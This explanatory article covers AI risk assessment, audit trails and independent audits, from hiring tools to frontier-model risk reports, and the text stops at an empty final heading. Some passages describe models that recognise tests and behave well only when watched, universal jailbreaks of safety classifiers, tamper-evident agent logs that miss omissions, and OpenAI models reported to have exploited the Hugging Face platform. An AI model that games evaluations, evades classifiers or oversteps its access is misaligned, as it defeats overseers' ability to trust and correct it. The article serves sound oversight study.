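# Risk assessment before deployment and independent audits in the governance of AI

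## What are AI risk assessments, audit trails and independent audits?

Risk assessments, audit trails and independent audits are three practices for governing artificial intelligence (AI). A risk assessment is a structured judgement, made before the decision to deploy a system, of what harm the system could do, how likely and severe that harm is, and whether the safeguards are sufficient. An audit trail is a set of time-stamped records from which investigators can reconstruct what the system did. An audit checks a system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. It is independent when an outside party with no stake in the result carries it out. The company being audited is called the auditee. Accountants, aircraft makers and medical-device firms used versions of these practices long before anyone applied them to AI. In AI, they now cover ordinary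 software as well as the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

Suppose an employer wants to buy a program that scores recorded video interviews and passes the highest scorers on to a recruiter. Risk assessments, audit trails and independent audits each raise different questions about the program, and those questions change once it is in use.

| | Before deployment | After deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
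| Risk assessment | Whom might the program score wrongly, for instance people with a speech impairment? How many would lose a job over it, and would a recruiter notice? | Do the earlier answers still hold now that the vendor has retrained the model, or the employer wants it for other jobs? |
| Audit trail | What must the program record so that someone can retrace a rejection later? | Which version scored this applicant, on what input and when, and did the recruiter follow the score? |
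| Audit | On test data, do the gaps between groups of applicants stay within the set limit? Did the employer do the assessment its policy requires? | Do the gaps stay within the limit for real applicants? Are the records complete? |

In the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) pointed out that a check before deployment can still change the design but may miss harms that appear only in the real world.

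An audit's conclusion also applies only to the criteria it used. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised itself as "100% accurate across all demographic groups", citing a test method of the American Civil Liberties Union. At the same time, it faced legal action in California, Illinois and the European Union, which concerned how it had obtained its pictures of faces, not its accuracy.

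### Who does the checking

A company's own employees can audit its systems (an internal audit), the company can hire an outside firm (a contracted audit), or someone with no stake in the result can do the work (an independent audit). Other industries classify audits as first-, second- or third-party. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own products. In a second-party audit, the other side of a contract checks them, as when a city tests facial recognition software it is buying. A third-party audit is done by an ostensibly independent outsider engaged for the purpose.

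Consultants are hard to classify under this scheme. Under the convention, a consultant paid by the auditee can count as a third party, but Raji and colleagues note that the payment may disqualify the work as external oversight. Audits by such consultants are often called second-party audits, according to *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit.

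Readers can learn more about an audit from the terms of its contract than from its label, as two audits of hiring tools that Bogen compares show. HireVue, which sells video-interview assessments, hired the auditing firm ORCAA. It then required readers to accept a legal agreement before they could see the report, which included no statement about how far HireVue had influenced the account of the findings. Academic researchers audited another hiring company, pymetrics, and published the contract, the audit protocol and the budget. Their university received the money as a research grant before they delivered any results, and pymetrics had no right to edit or withhold findings, except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still criticised the arrangement for apparent conflicts of interest.

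New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, is stricter on paper. Its definition of an independent auditor excludes anyone who helped develop or use the tool, the vendor's employees, and anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under audit.

Some people test a system without the company's cooperation, and sometimes without its knowledge. *AI auditing* (2024), a review of the field, looked beyond academia and found audit work by law firms, consultancies, journalists, civil-society groups and government bodies. By the older convention, much of this would not count as auditing, because journalists, for example, are not hired to audit the system. In AI, the term has widened to include them, partly because they produced some of the best-known findings.

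### Neighbouring terms

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. *Audit Cards* (2025) treats the audit as the formal process and the evaluation as the test that auditors run during it. If the interview program misjudges eight in a hundred sample candidates, that error rate is an evaluation result. It becomes audit evidence when an auditor compares it with a limit and reports whether the program passed. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), people sometimes say "evaluation" when they mean only a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items against which a computer scores the model's outputs.

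In red-teaming, testers look for failures by trying to make the system produce something harmful or forbidden. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less, because a better attacker might have succeeded. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) repeats earlier practitioners' warning that red-teaming "is not an audit" and that people who mistake it for one may share less about possible vulnerabilities.

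An impact assessment is broader and more open-ended than an audit. It covers the effects a system might have on people and society and the trade-offs behind its release, and the company itself usually writes it. According to Computer Weekly, the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation used the term only for assessments of future effects, and called the same exercise an "impact evaluation" when it covered past effects.

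Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard, and it is commonly based on an audit. Because AI systems change often, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that certificates lapse, or at least be reviewed, when the system changes in a way that matters.

"Assurance" is the least settled of these terms. Brundage and colleagues (2026) use it for the degree of confidence that an audit's conclusion justifies. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use it for an activity distinct from auditing. They say audits look mainly at outcomes, mostly after deployment, and aim to find fault, while assurance covers both the outcomes and the process that produced them, runs through the whole life of a system and aims at improvement. If an outsider interviewed the employer's staff about how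 they chose and tested the interview program, Brundage and colleagues would call that an audit, and Kim and colleagues would call it assurance.

The confusion over these terms matters because legislators write them into statutes. If a law requires "red-teaming" without specifying its purpose, a company can comply with either a broad search for unknown harms or a narrow test of one safeguard, and these need different testers and methods. Bogen worries that lawmakers and companies will end up with checkbox exercises and false confidence.

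Many people similarly took METR for the auditor of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and was then part of the Alignment Research Center, had early access to the model. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* rejects the title of auditor and describes the work as an informal pilot or research collaboration. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect the release. It could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never saw the final version. A reader who heard that GPT-4 had been "audited" would have assumed that almost none of these limits applied.

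### From principles to audits

Organisations began by publishing principles for AI. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) cites a count of at least 63 public and private initiatives that had done so by the start of 2020. A separate survey of 84 sets of principles found transparency in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68 and the avoidance of harm in 60. This broad agreement committed their publishers to little, because hardly any of the documents gave anyone the means to hold a company to them.

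Meanwhile, outsiders began to test products. The Gender Shades audit of 2018 found that commercial facial analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had regularly tested facial recognition for years without measuring such differences. When it measured them in 2019, it found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

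Audits of this kind tend to happen after a product has already affected people, and outside auditors usually see only a system's outputs. Raji, Smart and their co-authors, most of them at Google, therefore proposed a five-stage internal audit that a company would finish before launch. Auditors first review the intended use and its likely social effects (scoping), chart who is building the system and how it might fail (mapping), and gather the documents that describe its data and model (artifact collection). They then test the risks they have ranked highest (testing) and weigh the results before the company decides whether to launch (reflection). In an invented example, an audit of a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile found that it would fail more often for people with autism and for people whose culture treats smiling differently.

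In such an audit, employees judge a system against their company's own principles and report their findings to the company. In *Outsider Oversight*, two years later, Raji and colleagues objected that internal audits drift towards concerns that are easy to measure. They added that these audits can leave out people who are affected by a system but never use it, such as the residents of a neighbourhood under algorithmic policing.

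### The 2021 proposal

*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, published by Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues in 2021, between those two papers, proposed outside audits for "highly automated systems", which analyse data, reach a decision by algorithm and act on it. Its twenty authors included a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board and an employee of the reinsurer Swiss Re. They had in mind uses such as transport, health care and financial trading, where a failure can kill or ruin people. The plan is based on three principles.

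- *Assessment.* Before a system goes into use, its developers and operators list the risks to public safety, find acceptable ways to reduce them and disclose both. They consider everyone the system might affect, and they revisit the list when its assumptions go out of date.
- *Audit trail.* The system records its actions and their context in enough detail to explain failures and near-misses, much as a flight recorder does. The authors wanted companies to publish such data in anonymous form.
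- *Adherence.* The system obeys the rules of each place and industry in which it operates. A robot in an assisted-living home, for example, falls under the city's privacy rules and also under health-care regulation.

For the third principle, the authors wanted each industry to have a national oversight board that would rule on doubtful cases that audits reveal. Local chapters could add their own requirements, so Nevada, for example, might adapt a national vehicle board's decisions. The authors conceded that this would create more regulatory bodies and add to costs, but they still preferred many small boards to one large regulator.

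Auditors would work from binary rules, which a system either meets or does not. An open, consensus-based process would derive these rules from existing laws, guidelines and good practice. A rule could require an employer to have compared selection rates for men and women within the past year, but it could not simply require the program to be fair. With rules this specific, two auditors with the same evidence should reach the same verdict. However, such rules cover only harms that somebody has already thought of, and Bogen makes the same complaint about narrow assessments in general.

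The paper takes financial accounting as its model. It recounts that when common accounting principles took effect in the United States in 1973, the Securities and Exchange Commission required listed companies to adopt them in less than 18 months, and that investors have since trusted audited accounts, except in cases of fraud such as Enron's. For AI, the paper names three possible enforcers.

Insurers need to know how likely an accident is and, if one happens, who caused it. In the paper's example, a garage repairs a self-driving car's flat tyre, the repair throws off the sensors, and the car crashes. Nobody can apportion the blame without records from each party that handled the car. Insurers could refuse cover to companies that lack risk assessments and continuous logs, and since most companies rely on insurance, audits would spread.

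Courts decide what level of caution the law expects (the standard of care) and hold those who fall below it negligent. For example, after a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, a court might rule that such cars need a human in the front seat who is ready to take over. Courts could also come to expect independent audits. Another suggestion is no-fault compensation, modeled on workers' compensation, which would give developers less reason to hide their mistakes.

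Government agencies can interpret existing statutes as requiring audits, and can fine or close companies that don't comply. The authors nevertheless preferred to start with incentives, such as tax benefits or conditional subsidies, because the systems were new and regulators were still learning the risks. That preference is in tension with their own precedent, in which a regulator achieved the result by issuing an order.

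The paper reports no test of its framework on a working system. Its authors expected the framework to need "testing and refinement", a caveat that Shneiderman repeated in the University of Maryland's *Making AI safe with independent audits*. The authors also wrote that AI auditors bore no legal liability at the time for a false report and risked only their reputations.

### The turn to frontier developers

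From 2023, attention moved to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Pass-or-fail rules did not suit these models well. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2024) called compliance audits ideal where possible, but inappropriate in many areas because standards were still emerging. It therefore counted evaluations for dangerous capabilities as audits, alongside audits of security, deployment, training design and governance.

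The distinction between before and after deployment also became less clear. An employer starts using a hiring tool on a particular day, but a frontier developer may use a model internally without ever selling it, or give a released model access to the internet and so change what it can do. *A Causal Framework* proposes that auditors examine each change that gives a model more opportunities to act. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose auditing the whole company, including its security and how it makes decisions about safety.

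Brundage and colleagues also wrote that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as any customer, developers took part voluntarily, and nearly all checks were one-off. A few efforts came closer. METR, which had declined to be called an auditor for its work on GPT-4, reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first to reach the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels they propose for grading audits. Three of the paper's authors are affiliated with METR.

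These practices now exist in some form for both hiring tools and frontier models, mostly on terms that the audited companies accept or set. Their value depends on whether they reveal or reduce risk and on what makes companies submit to them.

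## How is risk assessed before an AI system is deployed?

A risk assessment ends in a decision to deploy a system, change it, restrict it or drop it. The steps leading to that decision are much the same for a hiring tool as for a frontier model. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the employer considering the interview-scoring program might go through them.

1. *Define the system and its use.* The employer records which version it would buy, for which jobs, and what a low score leads to. Here, it leads to automatic rejection.
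2. *Identify the hazards and the people affected.* The program may misjudge people with a speech impairment. The employer expects 200 qualified applicants with one next year.
3. *Estimate likelihood and severity.* In a trial, the program rejects 30% of qualified applicants with a speech impairment and 10% of the others. Over a year, that means 60 rejections in the affected group where equal treatment would mean 20, so 40 people would lose a chance at a job.
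4. *Compare the result with a limit set in advance.* Before the trial, the employer decided to accept a gap of at most 5 percentage points. The gap is 20.
5. *Add safeguards.* The employer lets any applicant choose an interview with a recruiter instead.
6. *Judge the remaining risk.* If half of the 200 choose a recruiter, and recruiters reject 10% of them, total rejections fall from 60 to 40. The gap is still 10 points.
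7. *Decide.* The employer could drop the program, or use it only to move people forward and have a recruiter review every low score.
8. *State what would reopen the decision.* A retrained model, a new kind of job or a gap above 5 points among real applicants would each require a new assessment.

The employer has to set the limit before it sees the trial results, or it will be tempted to decide that 10 points is acceptable. It also has to check its guess about the safeguard, because if just a tenth of the affected applicants choose a recruiter, rejections fall only from 60 to 56.

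This sequence comes from general risk management. ISO 31000, an international guideline for organisations of any kind, runs from setting the scope and criteria, through identifying, analysing and evaluating risks, to treating and monitoring them. Its companion, IEC 31010, catalogues techniques for each step. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted the approach in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, which groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Falco and colleagues point out that risk standards generally rank hazards by probability and severity, and that the ranking helps determine how much human oversight a system needs. ISO 31000 and the NIST framework leave each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable.

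The employer can estimate the probability of a wrong rejection by counting wrong rejections in a trial, but nobody can estimate the probability of a terrorist attack with an engineered virus that way. Governments and developers therefore use quite different forms of assessment.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments have had to assess their automated decision systems since April 2019. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that employment and transport agencies, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police have done so. They use the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that converts answers into points.

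The assessment has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, including 55 for the data a system uses and 52 for its effects on people and the environment. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultation, audit trails and ways to contest a decision. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's tier: Level I (up to 25%, little or no impact), Level II (26% to 50%, moderate), Level III (51% to 75%, high) or Level IV (above 75%, very high).

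Suppose a system scores 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III. If the department has 62 mitigation points, the deduction lowers the score to 76.5 (45%), and the system moves to Level II. With 61 points, the department gets no deduction and the system stays in Level III. Higher levels have stricter requirements for peer review and for human involvement in decisions.

Because points are added together, harmless answers about data or design can lower the overall rating of a system that gravely affects people. A system with the worst possible answer to every question about impact, and no points for anything else, would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, which is rated "moderate impact". No real project would score like that, but it illustrates the problem. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so not knowing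 the answer to a risk question makes a system look safer.

Departments fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, they must publish the final results and review them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

### Capability thresholds

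Frontier developers mostly assess what a model can do, because they can test that more easily than they can predict who will misuse it. They name a dangerous capability in advance and commit to specific safeguards if a model reaches it. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

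OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it.

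OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI acts before it has proof that a model can do this. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its forthcoming model Astra, and it began to apply stricter controls.

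A threshold works only for dangers that someone has listed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found it odd that Anthropic left cyber risks out of the core threats in its August 2026 report, even if cyberattacks would not meet the company's definition of catastrophe.

### Safety cases

In a safety case, the developer sets out the full argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, so that critics can challenge any step. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written safety cases. Anthropic (2025) tried a similar form of argument in a pilot report on sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, before its own policy required one.

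Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives a fuller example. It sets out an argument in eight numbered claims about misaligned models, meaning models with goals or behaviour their developer did not intend. One claim is that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it trained these models, and its tests of their behaviour. It judges that each line on its own makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

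The overall grade is stronger than any of its four supports, which is reasonable if the supports fail independently. If two independent checks would each miss a problem one time in five, both would miss it one time in 25. But if a single flaw defeats both checks, such as a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, both would still miss the problem one time in five. A safety case makes this dependence visible, whereas a questionnaire or a single threshold does not, but it takes far more work to write and more expertise to check than a department could provide for every benefits system.

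### One report, from threat to decision

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as a whole but concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable. Anthropic had already released that model along with its pre-release test results, so the decision was whether to keep developing and selling its models under the existing safeguards.

One of the four threats in the report is that individuals or small groups with modest resources use a model to make a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's most direct evidence is a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. Participants with only the internet scored 25%, while those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. The second score was 2.53 times the first,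 below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times. All the plans still contained critical failures.

A ratio of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, and the trial's margin of error extends to 76%, so the result did not show that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out the need for its stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, and has since required them for every model with similar or greater general capabilities. It did not repeat the trial with Opus 4.6 because it reserves such expensive trials for weaker models that might not need ASL-3.

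The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate programs that read a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material in real time. Anthropic pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for each new "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past the classifiers on a range of questions. On average, more than 100 hackers took part each month. Some customers are exempt from the blocking, including a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions.

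To judge the remaining risk, Anthropic reasoned that a non-expert would need help over weeks or months, so an attacker would need a jailbreak that kept working. It had earlier predicted that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February it knew of no such jailbreaks in more than six months, though fixing those that hackers and testers reported privately had taken longer than it had hoped. It rated the risk "very low but not negligible" and concluded that the benefits of continuing outweighed it.

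The section on automated research has weaker evidence. The worry is that a model that can do most of researchers' work could advance technology, including AI, faster than societies can adjust. On one internal test, Anthropic had set 0.6 as the score below which it could rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. On another set of tests, the model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks, so the tests could no longer measure its limits.

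Anthropic then used a survey of 16 technical staff. None of them thought it more likely than not that, with better tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. They reported that the model could not manage ambiguous, week-long tasks by itself. Anthropic rated the risk "very low". METR reviewed this part of the report and observed in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the conclusion rested mainly on the survey.

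The verdict on weapons lasted six months, until Anthropic disclosed in August that its biological classifiers had not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The same setting had turned off both blocking and logging. About 50,000 people had generated some 133 million exchanges on those platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

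Anthropic searched the transcripts with another of its models, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, but it saw "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It changed its February rating from "very low" to "low", because the first report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Better tests of the model would not have caught the mistake, because it was made in the first step of the procedure, defining the system and its use.

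### What clean tests prove

Much of the case for releasing any system rests on tests in which nothing went wrong. Statistics limits what a developer can conclude from such tests, even perfect ones.

Let *p* be the unknown rate at which a system fails, and suppose it gets through *n* independent tests without a failure. The chance of that is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

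(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a system used a million times a day would fail about 1,000 times a day, yet it would have had about a 5% chance of passing every test. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but 3,000 tests cannot establish that. To lower the bound to one failure a day at the same usage, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

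Small samples are much worse. If Anthropic's 16 staff had been a random sample, their unanimous answer would be compatible with up to 17% of their colleagues disagreeing. (The exact formula gives 17%; the shortcut of 3/*n* is a little high for so small a sample.)

The bound also depends on two assumptions that developers seldom meet. One is that the tests are independent. If testers produced 3,000 prompts by rewording 100 originals, and the system handles every version of a prompt the same way, they have in effect run 100 tests, and the bound is 3%.

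The other assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Suppose they cover the kinds of request that make up 90% of use, while the other 10% are in languages nobody tested. In the worst case, every request in those languages fails, and the upper bound on the overall failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 10%. Running more tests of the kinds already covered would not bring it below 10%.

The assumption that requests are random fails for deliberate attackers, who search for a request that works and then repeat or share it. A model that fails on one request in a million can fail every time for someone who has found that request. Anthropic therefore counts the days on which an effective jailbreak is publicly available instead of relying on a failure rate.

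### Where tests mislead

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test. Suppose it recognises 2,700 of 3,000 tests. Only the other 300 show how it acts when it believes the situation is real, so the bound for that behaviour is 1%, ten times what the test report would suggest. The developer may not know which 300 they are. In February, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence about it. In August, it listed among the limitations of its argument that models might recognise tests more often than it believed and might have stronger hidden abilities. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

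Testers can also fail to draw out what a model can do, a problem known as weak elicitation. A model may do badly because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor tools, too little time or unclear instructions. Anthropic found that its later model Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed to develop a novel biological or chemical weapon. Reviewers at MCNAIR objected that much of this finding depended on people trying and failing to get expert-level help from the model, and that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, with only three commenting on chemical weapons. More experts might have drawn better answers from the model. Anthropic described its judgement as uncertain and kept the previous model's biological safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, which it released alongside Mythos 5.1.

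Developers can test some risks only indirectly. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps a terrorist release a virus, so developers use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory methods. On one set of illustrated virology questions in the February report, human experts scored 22% and Opus 4.6 scored 48%. But every model in the comparison beat the experts, including ones that Anthropic considers safe enough for its basic safeguards, so beating the experts does not by itself show that a model is dangerous. Anthropic wrote that it found it hard to infer from such results how much a model would help a real attacker over months of work, partly because experts disagree about how much depends on hands-on skill. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic conceded that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model did better on tests somebody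 built.

Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate conclusion about it misleading within days or weeks. After releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier because it was blocking too many harmless requests. The company checked that the new version still generally caught harmful ones, but any tests of the old classifier were tests of a safeguard that had since changed. In late September 2026, OpenAI (2026) added information about a new product to its published safety documentation for Astra. The product's agents run continuously, which is a different use from answering one question at a time.

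Finally, a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 internally, including for research and security work, before releasing it. By August 2026, the company had an unreleased successor to its best public models, called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable and had not been through the full set of pre-release tests. Anthropic's August report does cover Model 2, though, and also describes a review process before internal use.

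OpenAI has responded to the same problem with monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated checks on the company's more capable models whenever they use tools during training or testing. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its system finds concerning activity. The checks use roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the models they monitor.

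### Do assessments change decisions?

Critics of self-assessment suspect that companies and agencies write these documents to justify decisions they have already made. Brundage and colleagues write that "grading their own homework" has a "checkered track record in many industries".

Risk assessments can include generic answers. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that ranks employment insurance files awaiting recalculation, the department had to explain how it would keep the system to its stated purpose. Its answer opens with a statement that could apply to any system, that strict adherence to the Treasury Board's guidelines is "crucial".

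Anthropic's changes to its thresholds are more serious. Its threshold for novel weapons used to cover a model that could "significantly help" attackers. The version it applied in August 2026 requires that the model be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give relevant attackers significant help, but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold. A company that rewrites its limit when its models may have reached the old one gives up the main benefit of setting a limit in advance, though the new wording may describe the danger better. GovAI, discussing an earlier revision of Anthropic's policy, thought it better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place commitments it would not follow.

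Astra is the best evidence on the other side. OpenAI tested it over a few days in early August and announced the result the morning after reaching its conclusion. It paused internal work with the model unless the work met stricter security requirements. By 18 August, it had also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed this slowdown partly to a separate incident in which other OpenAI models had exploited the AI platform Hugging Face, so the assessment does not fully explain it.

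In September, OpenAI released Astra, its first model at the Critical level, with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview*. The company had planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers at first. The assessment thus delayed some work on the model and restricted its use but did not prevent its release.

Assessments have also changed the form of a release. Anthropic (2026) issued one new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because of its capabilities. In November 2026, it went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Because that pause applies to new models in general, it is weaker evidence of the effect of any one assessment.

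In each of these cases, the company that built the model also chose the threshold, judged the evidence and decided when to go ahead. California's law on frontier AI relies on much the same arrangement. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), developers under this law design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims.

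## What records let investigators reconstruct a failure?

A government body can verify a developer's claims only if somebody recorded what the system did. Investigators arrive after the harm, when the company may have already replaced the model, so they depend on the audit trail.

### What a log contains

Suppose the employer now uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by operating other software, to write to job applicants. One morning, the agent rejects twelve people who have not yet had an interview. The log of this invented case has five entries. (A tool call is a request from the agent to another program.)

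| Time | Who acted | Entry | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 09:02:11 | Recruiter 14 | Instruction: reject everyone who scored below 50 for the warehouse job | Who asked for what? |
| 09:02:12 | Agent platform | Model version 3.2, standing instructions version 7, may send email without approval | Which version ran, with what settings and permissions? |
| 09:02:15 | Agent | Tool call: find warehouse applicants with scores below 50. Result: 60 people, 12 of them with a score of 0 | What information did the agent act on? |
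| 09:02:19 | Agent | Tool call: send rejections to these 60. Result: 60 sent | What did it do, and to whom? |
| 09:40:03 | Recruiter 14 | Stops the agent, writes to 12 applicants | When did a person step in, and how? |

The third entry shows that the failure occurred because the database stored a missing score as zero, so the agent followed its instruction correctly on false data. If the log held only the agent's request without the result, an investigator might well blame the model. The second entry shows that the employer had let the agent send email without approval, and it records the version an investigator would need to rerun.

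Logs need more fields when agents delegate tasks to one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording the calling agent's identity, the task, the authorisation the agent used, the time and the outcome, with a reference to the parent task so that an investigator can follow the chain back to a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Other fields depend on the industry. For example, Falco and colleagues say a medical device should record its sensor readings and every keypress.

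### Detecting changes to the log

The database vendor in this example has a motive to alter the third entry. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short string, its fingerprint. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find another text that has the same one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it:

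*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *e*ᵢ is the text of entry *i*, *H* is the hash function and *h*ᵢ is the resulting fingerprint. If the vendor changes the third entry, its text no longer matches *h*₃. If the vendor also replaces *h*₃, *h*₄ and every later fingerprint are wrong, because the software computed *h*₄ from the old *h*₃ and each later fingerprint from the one before it.

However, someone who controls the whole log can rewrite it and recompute every fingerprint, so others still have to trust whoever keeps it. The employer therefore has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to an outsider, whose copy would not match a rewritten chain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a blockchain for this purpose but says a trusted timestamping service could also work.

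Even with an outside copy, a hash chain cannot prove that a log is complete or that its entries were true when written. If the agent's software never writes the fourth entry, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. With so few cases, the outside log's true miss rate could still be as high as about one in ten. In the hiring example, the email provider's records would show 60 messages even if the agent's log omitted them.

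It is easier to prove that an agent exceeded its permissions than to prove that it never did. One authentic log entry, compared with a complete list of the agent's permissions, can prove a violation. To show that none occurred, an auditor needs independent records that would have captured any violation.

### Flight recorders and near misses

The usual model for such records is the flight recorder. David Warren, an Australian scientist, proposed a cockpit recorder in the 1950s after working on the unexplained crashes of the Comet, an early jet airliner. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, who later co-wrote the 2021 proposal for independent audits, suggested an "ethical black box" for robots. It would continuously record a robot's sensor readings, its internal state and, where possible, the reasons for its decisions. If the robot hurt someone, investigators could use the record to find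 out why.

Recorders improved aviation safety because independent agencies read them and could recommend changes. After a serious crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board takes the recorder to its own laboratory, so the airline does not choose which data investigators see. Falco and colleagues stress that investigators also need witnesses and physical evidence, and that in 2021 robotics had neither a standard recorder nor an established process for investigating accidents.

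Most failures do not end in a crash, and these near misses can expose a fault before it kills anyone. In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly triggered software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. The crew regained control and landed, but their written report left out important details, including the procedure they used to recover. The next day, the same aircraft crashed with a different crew, killing all 189 people on board. The flight recorder held data from both flights, but nobody had examined the first flight's data before the crash.

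Since 1976, US pilots have been able to report near misses to a confidential system run by NASA. NASA removes the pilots' names, and the aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish them. Pilots might otherwise not confess mistakes to the regulator, which can take away their licences. Aviation still publishes less than Falco and colleagues want for AI. In the airline data-sharing programme they describe, companies disclose incidents voluntarily, and the public sees only approved analyses of the combined data.

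### What the law requires

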